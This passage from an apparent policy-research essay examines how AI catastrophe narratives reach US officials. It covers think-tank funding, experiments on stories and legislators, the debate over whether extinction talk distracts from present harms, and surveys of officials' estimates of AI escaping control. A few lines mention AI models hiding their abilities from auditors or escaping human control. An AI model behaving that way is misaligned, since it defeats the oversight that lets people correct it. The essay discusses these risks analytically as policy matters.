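Open Philanthropy spent far more on think tanks than on its first fellows. Politico lists $55 million for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) before its launch in 2019 and $42 million more in 2021. Open Philanthropy gave RAND $5.5 million in April 2023 to study risks from advanced AI, and $10 million a month later for biosecurity. It also made several grants to the Center for a New American Security. In late 2022 it gave $5.2 million to the Center for AI Safety, which published the extinction statement in May 2023.

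People also moved between these institutions. Jason Matheny was CSET's first director, then worked in Biden's White House, then became RAND's chief executive and a trustee of Anthropic. He once sat on Horizon's advisory board. Zwetsloot had worked at CSET. A staffer who gets similar advice from a Horizon fellow, a RAND witness and a CSET report should not count it as three independent opinions, though all three could still be right.

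Politico's best evidence of attempted influence concerns RAND. In April 2023 a RAND researcher, Jeff Alstott, emailed a detailed plan for licensing advanced AI to members of another philanthropic network. He wrote that he had shared it with about 40 congressional staffers from both parties, and asked the recipients to keep it off the public internet. RAND said he asked for this because the plan wasn't final. Alstott testified to a Senate panel about existential risk that September, and Senator Mitt Romney said the testimony of Alstott and others "underscored the fright that exists in my soul". RAND said its funders do not affect its conclusions.

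Romney's remark is good evidence that warnings from think tanks reach senators, but weaker evidence that they create the fear, since "underscored" suggests he was already frightened. Matheny claimed a more practical influence. According to the Washington Examiner, he told an internal meeting in October 2023 that RAND's analyses had "informed new export controls" and an executive action due the next week. He may have overstated RAND's role because he was speaking to his own staff, but his claim is more specific than anything either newspaper established about a Horizon fellow.

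Funding did not produce a uniform message. CSET told Politico that some of its researchers stressed AI's present harms, and it later published Lohn's argument that a p(doom) can conceal how little the speaker knows. Horizon fellows have also gone to the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, and to the Foundation for American Innovation, which employs Hammond, the witness whose forecast was shortened by three years in a House hearing. The Foundation for American Innovation runs its own Conservative AI Policy Fellowship, and participants in the workshop advertised in Harvard's *AI Innovation Security Policy Workshop* (2026) have gone on to both its programmes and Horizon's.

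Officials can also hear from think tanks that doubt AI will cause a catastrophe. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, whose donors include large technology companies, took part in Schumer's forum on doomsday scenarios. Its funding doesn't make its arguments wrong, just as Moskovitz's money doesn't make RAND's wrong.

### Lobbyists and elections

Technology companies also reach officials through lobbying. Lazzaro reports that Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent nearly $69 million on federal lobbying in 2022, before the extinction statement and before most legislators had heard of ChatGPT. Much of that lobbying concerned taxes, competition law and other subjects unrelated to AI.

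Donors then began spending on elections to influence AI policy. In August 2025 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and other backers launched Leading the Future, a political action committee opposed to strict AI rules, with more than $100 million. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour safeguards.

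| Payer | Recipient or purpose | Sum | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | First cohort of fellows | $2.9 million | 2022 |
| All recorded donors | Horizon | $30.1 million | 2022–24 |
| Open Philanthropy | CSET | $97 million | 2019–21 |
| Open Philanthropy | RAND, AI and biosecurity | $15.5 million | 2023 |
| Five technology companies | Federal lobbying on all subjects | Nearly $69 million | 2022 |
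| Andreessen Horowitz, Brockman and others | Leading the Future | More than $100 million | 2025 |
| Anthropic | Public First Action | $20 million | 2026 |

The totals don't show which side officials hear more from, because the money buys different things. A fellow can explain *AI 2027* to a senator over several months, while a campaign advertisement may persuade the senator that talking about AI is risky without explaining any scenario. The table has no entry for the groups concerned with present harms, which Raji thought in 2023 were outmatched.

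### How to find a tilt

A researcher could start by collecting everything that offices with fellows said about AI in the year before and the year after each fellow arrived, along with what similar offices without fellows said over the same period. Suppose that the share of statements mentioning catastrophe rose from 10% to 30% in the offices with fellows and from 10% to 25% in the others. The fellows could then account for only about five of the 20 percentage points, and the rest of the rise probably reflects the news.

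Similar offices are hard to find, because a senator who takes an AI fellow may already be planning to do more about AI and would have talked about it more even without the fellow. Horizon's matching process could help. Most fellows receive several offers and can accept only one. The offices they turn down also wanted them, so comparing the office each fellow chose with the ones that fellow turned down would remove much of the problem. Some bias would remain, because a fellow who worries about catastrophe may prefer a senator who already shares that worry.

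The researcher should also count the witnesses an office suggests and the questions it drafts, because a fellow might change what a member hears without changing what the member says in public. Only 15 placements in Congress were known by late 2025, and some of them may have been in biosecurity. With so few, one talkative senator could skew the result, so the study could detect a large tilt but probably not a small one.

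Neither Politico nor the Washington Examiner attempted such a comparison. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, an evaluation for potential donors, relied on interviews with fellows and other people in Washington policy. It reported that every fellow had found a placement and that everyone who finished the fellowship had stayed in policy or public service. These results measure whether Horizon builds careers, its stated purpose, but not what fellows told their bosses about AI. Because Horizon helps arrange the matches, it is well placed to find out which offices made offers that fellows turned down, and it could give that list to an independent researcher.

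## Do catastrophe stories move legislators, and do they crowd out other harms?

There is little evidence that stories about AI catastrophe influence legislators, though both campaigners and critics assume they do. Campaigners tell the stories hoping to make legislators act, while critics fear that legislators will act on them and neglect the harm AI is already doing. In one experiment, a story about AI made legislators' offices more likely to click on a link, but in another, a story about childcare made legislators slightly less willing to act. There is also little sign that talk of extinction has drawn attention away from other AI harms, although the best experiments on this studied the public rather than legislators.

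### An email to every state legislator

The closest direct test took place in late 2021, when Schiff and Schiff worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 US state legislative offices (*Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting*, 2023). Each office received one of six emails at random. Some told a story, some offered expert information, and the rest, as a control, only described the think tank. Each type came in two versions, one about technological competition and one about ethics.

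*In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (Schiff and Schiff, 2024) gives examples of the stories, including one about growing competition between the United States and China and another about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition software. All the emails invited legislators to a webinar that December. The researchers recorded who clicked on the links and who registered for the webinar or attended it.

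Emails with stories raised legislators' engagement by 34% compared with the control emails, and emails with expert information raised it by 28%. The researchers treat the two as equally effective. Legislators responded as much to emails about ethics as to emails about competition, regardless of party.

These percentages are relative increases, so the number of extra offices depends on how many would have responded anyway. Suppose each type of email went to 2,400 offices and 5% of the control group, or 120 offices, responded. A 34% increase would bring that to about 161 offices for the story, and a 28% increase would bring it to about 154 for the fact sheet, a difference of about seven offices nationwide.

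A campaigner can therefore expect a story to get more attention than a plain introduction, but not much more than good information would. The experiment can't show whether the story changes anyone's mind, because a staffer may have clicked instead of the legislator and the researchers did not measure votes or bills. Neither story was about a catastrophe, and the experiment took place before ChatGPT existed. A story about human extinction might have attracted more interest, or the offices might have deleted it as science fiction.

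Legislators in states that had not yet passed laws on AI were more likely to respond. This suggests that some of the interest came from the subject's novelty, which has since worn off.

### A story that backfired

Winett, Niederdeppe and colleagues (2021), in *When “Tried and True” Advocacy Strategies Backfire*, surveyed state legislators about childcare after giving some of them a story to read. They invited 7,387 legislators in autumn 2019 and analysed 623 responses. One group read an argument for public spending on childcare. A second group read the same argument as part of a story about Alisha and Jason, a Denver couple who could not find affordable care for their two children. A third group read a combination of the two, and a control group read nothing.

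Neither the story nor the argument increased support for the policies. Legislators who read only the story were less inclined than the control group to discuss the policies with colleagues, introduce them for debate or ask a staffer for a brief. The difference, 0.36 points on a seven-point scale, was barely statistically significant, and the researchers tested several outcomes, so it could be due to chance. But the story also made legislators agree more with arguments against the policies, and it weakened favourable beliefs more among Republicans than among Democrats.

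The same story had raised support among the general public that autumn. Winett and colleagues suggest that legislators are harder to persuade because they have to balance budgets and defend their records, and because they use stories themselves to advance their goals. Many had also debated childcare before. If that familiarity explains the result, AI scenarios probably worked better on legislators in 2023 than they do now, after three years of hearings and party disputes.

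The two experiments are compatible because a legislator can find a story interesting enough to open and still reject the policy that comes with it. Who tells the story may also matter. Brennen (2025), in *Emails with personal stories may be more likely to catch lawmakers’ attention*, describes research on emails from researchers to policymakers about substance use. Nobody can describe living through an AI takeover the way Williams could describe his own arrest. The nearest equivalent is an insider such as Coxon, the researcher who resigned from Anthropic.

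A better test would follow legislators' positions on real bills. Adam Zelizer did this in a southern state legislature, as he explains in the Niskanen Center's *Policymakers follow informed expertise*. He prepared briefings on 16 bills and briefed about 75 legislators, each on four bills he picked at random, to see whether a briefing changed a legislator's position. The Niskanen Center presents his work as an optimistic account of lawmakers, but his briefings gave them information about bills rather than scenarios. Researchers could adapt his design to AI by adding a catastrophe scenario to half of the briefings.

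### The case that extinction talk is a distraction

In summer 2023, soon after the extinction statement appeared, many critics argued that it would draw attention away from present harms. *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, by Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, explains how this could happen. Governments pass only so many laws a year, and institutions have limited attention. People also take cues from one another about what deserves notice, so a dramatic danger can attract far more attention than the evidence warrants. Action on harms that researchers have already documented, including mass surveillance, biased decisions and disinformation, would then be delayed.

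Laws written for superintelligence may also work badly for other problems. Richards and colleagues give the example of limits on releasing open-source models. Such limits make sense if the aim is to stop an AI from escaping human control, but they could make AI less transparent and protect monopolies. *AI and the falling sky*, a paper on the same criticism, adds that technology leaders have a conflict of interest when they lead the public debate about ethics.

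A House of Lords committee agreed with the critics. It called fears for human existence exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*. The committee still thought nobody could rule out a catastrophe.

The crowding-out argument is strongest when it is about time rather than concern. A senator may care about biased algorithms as much as ever and still have only one free morning for a hearing. Suppose a committee holds ten AI hearings a year and gives two of them to loss of control. If all ten would otherwise have covered present harms, those harms lose a fifth of their hearing time. But if alarm about AI persuaded the committee to hold 12 AI hearings instead of ten, with the extra two on loss of control, the added time came from another subject, such as broadband,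 and present AI harms lost none.

In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) break the charge that talk of existential risk crowds out other harms into claims they can check. One is that such talk leads politicians to concentrate their bills on future AI. They answer that in 2024 Governor Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes and other fake content but vetoed SB 1047, a bill on catastrophic risk. Biden's executive order also covered bias, fraud and job losses. They conclude that the charge is largely unsupported, though they accept that there may be some trade-offs, since removing bias from training data, for example, may do little to prevent an AI takeover.

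The examples show that politicians can deal with present harms while people around them talk about extinction. They don't show how many more laws on present harms would have passed without that talk. One of the writers works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against superintelligence, so he has a stake in the answer.

Swoboda and colleagues rely partly on a 2023 study by Erich Grunewald, who works in AI governance. Grunewald examined attention and funding after existential risk became prominent that spring. Google searches for AI ethics and for several of its best-known advocates held steady or rose. Funders kept supporting groups that work on present harms, and the Ford Foundation gave one of them, the Algorithmic Justice League, $1.33 million that August. Copyright was a possible exception, because searches for it fell somewhat in Grunewald's statistical model when interest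 in existential risk rose.

Grunewald admitted that each piece of evidence was weak. ChatGPT was making people curious about AI in general, so interest in ethics might have grown even faster without the warnings. The study also covered only a few months, and foundations often take longer to change their plans. The study is reasonable evidence against a sudden collapse in attention to present harms, but it provides little evidence about a slow decline.

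### What frightening headlines did to the public

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three survey experiments in 2024 to test whether catastrophe stories crowd out concern about other harms. They recruited 10,800 people, mostly Americans, with 1,500 from Britain. Participants read five headlines with short introductions, all on one topic: AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits. A control group read none. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in writing would not affect the answers.

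The extinction headlines made people more worried about extinction. On a five-point scale, they raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points in the February study and 0.25 in the June study. But they did not consistently make people less worried about immediate harms. In February, people who had read them rated AI as slightly more capable of causing those harms. Every group in the June study thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

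One result supports the critics. In the May study, people who had read about extinction rated the likely impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. This drop narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance after the researchers corrected for testing several hypotheses. The larger June study did not find the same drop, so the May result may have been chance. The paper's title slightly overstates its results, but there is no sign of a large effect.

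These ratings don't test the argument about time, because respondents can rate both dangers highly without having to divide limited hearing time between them, as a committee must. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people treat AI as human, similarly concludes that the experiments are evidence against distraction in individuals but leave open what happens to institutions' agendas, funding and regulatory attention.

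Public opinion is a poor guide to a committee's agenda. Schiff (2022) found in *Setting the Agenda for AI*, a dissertation on early American AI policy, that the public did not seem to play a key role in directing attention to AI's ethical effects, and that experts largely set the agenda. State legislators respond to their constituents and to national politicians, and politically engaged partisans influence them more strongly, according to CSMaP's *How Do State Lawmakers Decide What to Prioritize?* (2025). A committee chair could therefore spend a month on extinction while most voters worried about jobs, or ignore extinction even if voters feared it.

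### What committees discuss

The most relevant evidence from legislatures is in *Regulating AI* (2026), which compares the risks discussed in US state committee reports on AI with those discussed in research on human–computer interaction and related fields.

| Risk | Share of research papers | Share of committee reports |
|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | 46% | 44% |
| Relying too much on AI | 32% | 27% |
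| AI pursuing its own goals against people's | 48% | None |

If extinction were crowding out other subjects in these committees, their reports should at least mention it. But the study counted a report with one sentence on misinformation the same as a report with 20 pages on it. Committee reports also cover only part of what legislatures do, and California and New York have both passed laws on catastrophic AI risk.

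In Congress, only one of Schumer's nine forums was about doomsday scenarios. Leach found three narratives running through six Senate hearings, none of them about catastrophe. Even in the week of Coxon's warning, the AI-related bill that Speaker Johnson scheduled for a vote was about data centers.

Economic goals and rivalry with other countries may always have drawn more attention away from AI's present harms than catastrophe stories do. Schiff found that federal policymakers talked a good deal about AI's social and ethical effects but partly treated them as secondary to economic innovation and international competition. He finished the work in June 2022, before ChatGPT and the extinction statement, so neither can explain what he found. Critics who want legislators to spend more time on biased algorithms might gain more by challenging talk of a race with China than by challenging catastrophe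 stories.

Scenarios can also crowd out policies. Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025), in *The Stories We Govern By*, compare texts from a group that fears extinction, an investor who wants faster progress and a group that works on present harms. They argue that each kind of story makes fewer policies seem possible. People who fear extinction favour central control, those who want faster progress reject regulation, and some critics of present harms doubt that reform can work. Their argument is plausible, but the study covers only one text from each camp and no legislators.

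### The charge in reverse

People who worry about catastrophe complain in turn that concentrating on present harms delays preparation for much worse ones. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which maps arguments about AI risk, summarises their view that people become complacent because there has never been an AI catastrophe. On this view, people usually respond only to a crisis they can already see, and by then it may be too late. *Big bang, low bar* criticises a 2023 *Nature* editorial that told people to stop talking about an AI doomsday. Its title suggests that the worse a possible disaster is, the less evidence people should need before they look into it.

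This argument also has a weakness, because it could justify attention to almost any imagined disaster with bad enough consequences. Richards and colleagues compare it to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because hell would be infinitely bad. They point out that governments spend little on deflecting asteroids, although a large one could wipe out humanity. But the comparison works only if an AI catastrophe is also very unlikely, which the two sides dispute.

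Newsom's veto of SB 1047 is the best example of such a delay. One of his reasons was that the bill covered only the largest models and overlooked smaller, specialised ones that might be just as dangerous. A year later he signed SB 53, which put lighter duties on developers. Concern about other risks therefore helped to postpone a law on catastrophic risk, and perhaps to weaken it. But Newsom also worried about the burden on California's AI companies, and that alone might have led him to veto the bill.

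Some measures would help with both kinds of harm. Independent audits have already exposed bias in facial recognition and could also catch an AI that subverts human control, according to an article in TIME. Richards and colleagues oppose making the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, but they support research on detecting manipulative behaviour by AI. A legislature that requires audits would still have to decide what auditors look for, since a test for racial bias won't reveal whether a model is hiding its abilities.

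## Do officials who cite AI scenarios believe them?

An official who repeats a catastrophe story may believe it, find it convenient, or use it to signal something to an audience. A single quotation rarely shows which, but the three motives should lead officials to behave differently over time, and some of that behaviour is on the public record.

### What each motive would look like

In this section, officials believe a scenario if they think its events are likely enough to act on. For a disaster that kills everyone, a chance of a few per cent might be enough. Officials can also cite a scenario to support a measure they already wanted or to show an audience where they stand, and neither motive depends on how likely the events are.

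| | Belief | Convenience | Signalling |
|---|---|---|---|
| In private | Says much the same as in public | Mentions it when the measure comes up | Says less, or something different |
| When it is costly | Carries on, and may offend allies | Drops it if it points to the wrong policy | Drops it if the audience dislikes it |
| When attention fades | Persists | Persists while the measure has a chance | Stops until the next election or scandal |

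Evidence helps only if it is more likely under one motive than under the others. Suppose an observer initially thinks the three motives are equally likely for a particular senator. If the senator gives a speech about extinction in a week when everyone is giving one, the observer's estimate shouldn't change, because a senator with any of the three motives would give it. But suppose the senator votes for a safety law that the party's leaders and a large donor oppose, and that 30% of believers would do this but only 5% of each of the other two kinds of senator. The probability that the senator is a believer then rises from 33% to 75% (0.30 / (0.30 + 0.05 + 0.05)).

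Officials can also have mixed motives. A senator who is sincerely afraid may still wait until just before an election to say so, and people often come to believe what suits them.

### Using research without acting on it

Political scientists asked similar questions about ordinary research long before anyone wrote AI scenarios. *The Many Meanings of Research Utilization* (Weiss, 1979) distinguishes seven things people mean when they say officials "use" research, and four of them fit AI scenarios well.

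- Problem-solving: an official has a decision to make, looks for findings and acts on them.
- Enlightenment: ideas reach officials gradually and change how they see a problem, often without their remembering the source.
- Political: the official's mind is made up, and the research serves as ammunition.
- Tactical: the findings hardly matter, because the official points to the fact that research is under way, perhaps as a reason not to act yet.

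Weiss thought that enlightenment was common. *Carrie Conaway recommends "Research for policy's sake"* quotes an earlier article in which Weiss wrote that research mostly helps officials to "orient themselves to problems", and less often to choose a solution. This makes belief harder to detect, because a legislator whom *AI 2027* has persuaded to worry about self-improving AI may never propose anything in it. The lack of a bill is therefore weak evidence that the legislator doesn't believe the story.

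Officials cite AI scenarios when it is convenient. Weiss did not object to this as long as nobody distorted the findings. Sanders came close to distortion when he quoted a call to ban superintelligence in support of halting all data center construction.

### Playing to the voters

In *Congress: The Electoral Connection* (1974), the political scientist David Mayhew treated members of Congress as if they cared only about re-election. He knew this was a simplification, but it explained much of what they did. He described a form of signalling called position-taking, in which members make public statements that please voters, whether or not the statements lead to action. Voters reward members for holding the position, so a bill with no chance of passing can still be worth introducing.

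Park (2021), in *When Do Politicians Grandstand?*, measured something similar in House hearings. She paid online workers to read pairs of passages and choose the one with more grandstanding. A passage counted as grandstanding if the speaker praised or attacked somebody, took a position on a policy, or asked a question meant to embarrass the witness. Factual statements and questions that sought information counted as the opposite. The 169 workers who passed a qualifying test judged 3,000 passages, comparing each one with 20 others. Park then trained statistical models on their choices and used the models to score about a million statements from 0 to 100. The statements came from 12,820 hearings held between 1997 and 2016.

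She set aside 300 passages to test the models, and the models' scores on them correlated with the workers' judgements at 0.70. That is good enough for comparing averages over many statements, but not for judging one member by a single remark.

Park found that the same member grandstands more when in the minority. The member's grandstanding score rises by 0.6 points if different parties control Congress and the White House, and by 1.3 points if one party controls both. These effects are modest, since a member's score typically varies by about 4.3 points from one Congress to another. Members also scored about two points higher on committees that deal with foreign affairs or national security than on their other committees. Park argues that this is because members with little power to make policy make speeches instead.

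Democrats on the House China committee had very little power in June 2025. They were in the minority, Republicans held the White House, and the committee focused on a rival country and could not pass bills. Park would expect grandstanding in that setting, and Krishnamoorthi's film clip fits. But Tokuda, a Democrat on the same committee, used the end of her time to ask a careful question about loss of control, so the setting makes grandstanding more likely without determining what each member says.

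Members have an electoral reason to grandstand. Park found that members who grandstand more than they did in the previous Congress tend to win a larger share of the vote. Roll Call quoted the finding in *Why is Congress grandstanding?* (2021), and she later published it in *Electoral rewards for political grandstanding* (2023). Few voters watch hearings, so she assumes that members share their best lines through newsletters, press releases and social media. Hearings on where AI might lead are usually about problems, and Lewallen, Park and Theriault report in *Grandstanding in congressional hearings is not just about winning elections* (2024) that such hearings attract more grandstanding than hearings about solutions.

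Park's score can show that members are speaking to an audience, but not whether they believe what they say. A frightened member who shouts at an AI executive would score high, while a bored one who reads out an aide's factual question would score low.

Democrats' motives will be easier to judge after they take control of the House in January 2027. Park's estimates imply that they should grandstand about as much as before, because majority members also grandstand more when the president is from the other party. But they will then be able to schedule votes. If those who called for urgent action in September 2026 hold hearings on AI catastrophe but never bring a bill to the floor, it will look more likely that they were signalling, even allowing for the chance of a veto.

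### What did Vance take from *AI 2027*?

The only direct evidence that Vance read *AI 2027* is his remark to Douthat in May 2025, although Axios has since reported as fact that he read it. According to the extract in *SE Gyges' response to AI 2027*, an online debate about the scenario, Vance added that he hadn't listened to Kokotajlo's interview. Douthat told him that if he had read the paper he had "got the gist", then asked about a pause. Douthat did not ask what Vance thought of the story, so their interview doesn't show whether Vance finished it or found it likely. Gyges points out that the story includes a good deal about the vice president, which gave Vance at least one reason to be curious about it.

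Gyges thinks the safety message of *AI 2027* failed to reach Vance. So much of the story is about the race with China, Gyges argues, that readers come away more worried about Beijing than about AI, as Vance's answer about a pause shows. Another participant called that uncharitable, arguing that Washington had been thinking in terms of beating China for over a decade, so Vance didn't need *AI 2027* to teach him that. The participant added that Vance's willingness to consider a pause at all suggested he understood the danger of losing control.

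Gyges's argument is slightly stronger. Douthat brought up the pause, and Vance only declined to rule it out. Vance then worried that China would carry on alone, a concern that would have led him to oppose a pause even if he had never read *AI 2027*. Convenience therefore explains his answer at least as well as belief does. Still, if he had thought the whole story was nonsense, he could have said so, as other administration officials were doing at the time.

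The administration's policy since then has been closer to the choice that ends in disaster in *AI 2027*. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) quotes the Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026: "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". In June, Trump ordered the Pentagon to give soldiers and intelligence analysts the most advanced models sooner, much as the government does in the story's worse ending. But a vice president cannot overrule the president, so these decisions reveal little about what Vance believes.

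Vance's statements vary a good deal with the audience. In early September 2026 he told a Christian podcaster, who had asked about the end times, that there was "some really, really weird spiritual dark energy" around some uses of AI (Axios, 2026, *Vance sees some "spiritual dark energy" around AI*). Two weeks later, with Coxon's warning in the news, he told reporters that he didn't think Americans should be "scared of anything". He added that AI companies begging for regulation felt to him like "a bit of a Trojan horse" (Sunil, 2026, *JD Vance rejects calls to slow AI development*). Galbraith (2026), in *Vance's "Frankenstein" AI defense is a blueprint for 2028*, reads his half-sceptical manner as an act, and as a model for Republicans who want to move beyond Trump.

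That is a reasonable suspicion about a likely presidential candidate, but most of these remarks are also consistent with one steady opinion. In Paris in 2025 Vance compared AI to a sword, "dangerous in the wrong hands", and a sword doesn't act by itself. In late September 2026 he dismissed the idea of "Skynet", the machine that starts a nuclear war in the *Terminator* films, but warned that the newest models were a serious cybersecurity risk (IANS, *AI won't become Skynet, says Vance*, 2026). He seems to think the danger comes from people using AI rather than from AI acting on its own.

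His behaviour in private supports this reading. In April 2026, after a White House briefing on Anthropic's Mythos model, Vance called Musk, Altman, Amodei and other executives to discuss models that could hack, and told them that "we all need to work together on this", according to TheWrap's *JD Vance Holds AI Wake-Up Call With Tech CEOs*. The call was not public, though he may have expected it to leak. He had also championed deregulation, which the warning did not help. So Vance probably believes the scenario in which criminals or foreign governments use AI to break into everything, but there is no comparable sign that he expects AI to escape human control.

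Vance has changed his message on jobs and wealth. In August 2025 he called worries about AI a distraction from the larger threats of trade and immigration (NTD's *I Remain Very Skeptical AI Is Going to Destroy Everyone's Job* (2025)). In May 2026 he said that what he had read of Pope Leo's document on AI sounded "very profound" (Political Wire's *Vance Calls Pope Leo's AI Warnings Profound* (2026)). By December he was warning an audience at Samford University in Alabama that superintelligence could make Americans into something like wage slaves in their own country, according to the Russian site Infox (2026). RIA Novosti (2026), a Russian state news agency, adds that he feared extreme inequality of wealth. He may have changed his mind as the models improved, or he may have noticed what voters were worried about. The speech came after the midterms, which makes a motive tied to that election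 slightly less likely, but the next presidential campaign was about to begin.

### Schumer's silence and Sunak's reassurance

Schumer asked seventeen experts for their p(doom) but would not give reporters his own. His refusal is weak evidence of his motive. A believer might keep quiet to avoid causing panic, someone who only wanted a bill might see no use in a number, and a signaller might fear that any figure would annoy somebody.

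His choice of a closed room is slightly more useful evidence of what he believed. A senator who wanted to be seen worrying about doomsday would probably have wanted cameras, and few colleagues attended. He seems to have wanted to learn something, which is enlightenment in Weiss's sense. However, he and the other hosts then asked for committees to study AGI without naming the committees or setting a deadline. A less charitable observer might see this as tactical use, with more study replacing a decision.

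Sunak's case is similar. He read out the extinction statement and then said that Britain would not rush to regulate. This would have been reckless if he had thought extinction likely, but he said in the same speech that it was unlikely. A small risk might well justify a testing institute before it justifies a law. Someone who wanted only to frighten his listeners would have left out the doubts. But the doubts also helped to explain why he wasn't proposing a law, which makes his motives hard to judge.

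His warning led to a summit and an institute, which the AI companies were happy to support. He never had to choose between addressing the danger and something else he wanted, so there is no evidence that he would have given up anything to address it. His speech fits a sincere belief in a small risk slightly better than the alternatives, mainly because he acknowledged the uncertainty.

### Sanders keeps going

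Sanders passes the persistence test more clearly than anyone else here. Roe's *What Washington says about AGI*, published in January 2026, eight months before Coxon resigned, listed him among the few members of Congress who took both AGI and its dangers seriously. In April, Sanders published an article in the *Wall Street Journal* with the claim in its subtitle that AI kills jobs, equality, connection, democracy "and maybe the human race" (Currier (2026) reposted the opening). He announced his ban on superintelligence five days before Coxon's post, and in December, after the midterms, he was still asking the Senate for a pause.

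The electoral calendar does not easily explain why Sanders cites AI scenarios. He won re-election in 2024 and doesn't face voters again until 2030, if he runs at all. He also wrote to fellow senators and organised a closed-door briefing for them, without a public audience. The letter matches his speeches, though it soon reached a reporter, so it is imperfect evidence of what he says in private.

It is much harder to rule out that Sanders cites AI scenarios because they suit his politics. He has campaigned against billionaires for decades, and nearly every AI scenario he cites ends with a few of them becoming more powerful. The article's subtitle mentions the human race last, after four complaints he could have made about other industries. If extinction became less likely, he would still have most of his reasons for wanting to stop the companies.

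His position also carries little political risk. In June, the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) found that 86% of 1,007 likely voters wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems. A poll reported by Common Dreams in September found that more than two-thirds of American voters agreed with the proposal to pause AI and ban superintelligence. The institute campaigns for AI safety and chose the questions in its poll, but even if the true figure is much lower, few senators would lose an election for supporting an off switch.

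Sanders would give the strongest evidence that he believes the AI scenarios if he backed a measure that reduced the danger but left the billionaires richer. One example might be a law that let Anthropic and OpenAI continue under strict inspection but shut out their smaller rivals. His record so far is strong evidence that he is not just sending a passing signal, but it does little to show whether he believes the scenarios or finds them convenient.

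### Doubts off the record

The senior Democrat who told Solender anonymously that Coxon was wrong also said that people who make "extreme predictions like that" usually damage their own credibility. That week, dozens of the member's colleagues called for action under their own names. The member disagreed only anonymously, which suggests that the public statements made Democrats look more united than they were.

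The remark also shows that talking about extinction can hurt a legislator's standing with a committee's senior Democrat, even if it pleases the public. Citing a scenario to colleagues is therefore better evidence of belief than citing it on television. But the remark comes from one member, and outsiders can't compare it with what that member says in public. It is fair evidence that some doubters keep quiet, but it doesn't show whether the officials who cite scenarios believe them.

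The House roundtable of April 2026 was something in between, since members spoke under their own names but got little attention. Crane asked there whether people were engineering their own destruction, which he hadn't asked at the formal hearing seven months earlier. The smaller audience may have made him franker, or the news about Mythos may have alarmed him in the meantime. Most of the fears in the report posted by Rep. Dave Min's office were more ordinary. James Walkinshaw worried about federal workers giving sensitive data to chatbots, William Timmons about fake pornography, and Yassamin Ansari about AI's energy consumption and its use in the war with Iran. If many members privately expected a catastrophe, more of them might have mentioned it.

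### What surveys show

The simplest way to learn what officials believe is to ask them confidentially, but nobody seems to have published a survey that asks members of Congress or their aides how likely they think an AI catastrophe is. In an early 2026 survey that asked a different question, 57% of the aides who answered wanted a mixture of federal and state rules for AI (Institute for Family Studies, *New Survey Reveals Majority of Congressional Aides Favor Federal-State Hybrid*, 2026). HillFaith's *HILL STAFF VIEWS* adds that Republican aides were as likely to say this as Democratic ones, although Trump was trying to keep the states out. Since Republican aides will disagree with their party's president in a survey, surveys are a promising way to ask aides about catastrophe.

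Tkeshelashvili and colleagues come closest to answering this question. Between April and July 2026, the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, surveyed people who work on national security, 87% of whom were serving or had served in the US government. It sent 350 invitations and got 111 complete responses, or 32%. The researchers promised confidentiality and published no names, so respondents had little to gain by misstating their views.

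The respondents were more worried than their governments usually sound. Their median estimate of the probability that AI would be operating outside human control within ten years was 33%, and 87% put it at 10% or higher. They disagreed widely, and only half the answers fell between 15% and 75%. Among those who answered both questions, 61% thought the risk of catastrophe was already at or above the level they would accept.

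The respondents distinguished between losing control of AI and catastrophe. Only one in four put the probability of a global catastrophe caused by AI by 2050 at 10% or more. Many apparently expect that AI could escape human control, but that people would regain control or manage to live with the situation.

The survey probably overstates officials' worry. The researchers recruited people through their own professional contacts and asked them to suggest others, and people who think AI is important are more likely to spend up to 50 minutes on a questionnaire about it, even for $150. The Future of Life Institute, which wants to ban superintelligence, supported the work. If all 111 respondents answered the question about loss of control, about 97 of them gave it at least a 10% chance. If everyone who ignored the invitation would have given a lower figure, the share would fall from 87% of respondents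 to 28% of those invited. Even in that worst case, a sizeable minority of experienced officials would privately give loss of control a serious chance.

The respondents also gave these answers before OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face and before Coxon resigned, so neither event can explain them. But the results don't establish what politicians who quote scenarios in public believe, because only about 16 respondents had ever worked in Congress and the institute did not match anyone's answers to their speeches.

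Some officials might not trust a promise of confidentiality. Researchers who study opinions people may hide use a list experiment to address this. They could give 500 congressional aides three harmless statements about technology and ask only how many each aide agrees with. Another 500 would get the same list plus a fourth statement, "AI is likely enough to kill everyone that Congress should act now." If the first group agreed with 1.2 statements on average and the second with 1.5, about 30% of aides would hold the fourth view, and nobody would know which ones. With groups this size, the estimate might be off by about ten percentage points, which is precise enough to show whether private belief is common or rare.
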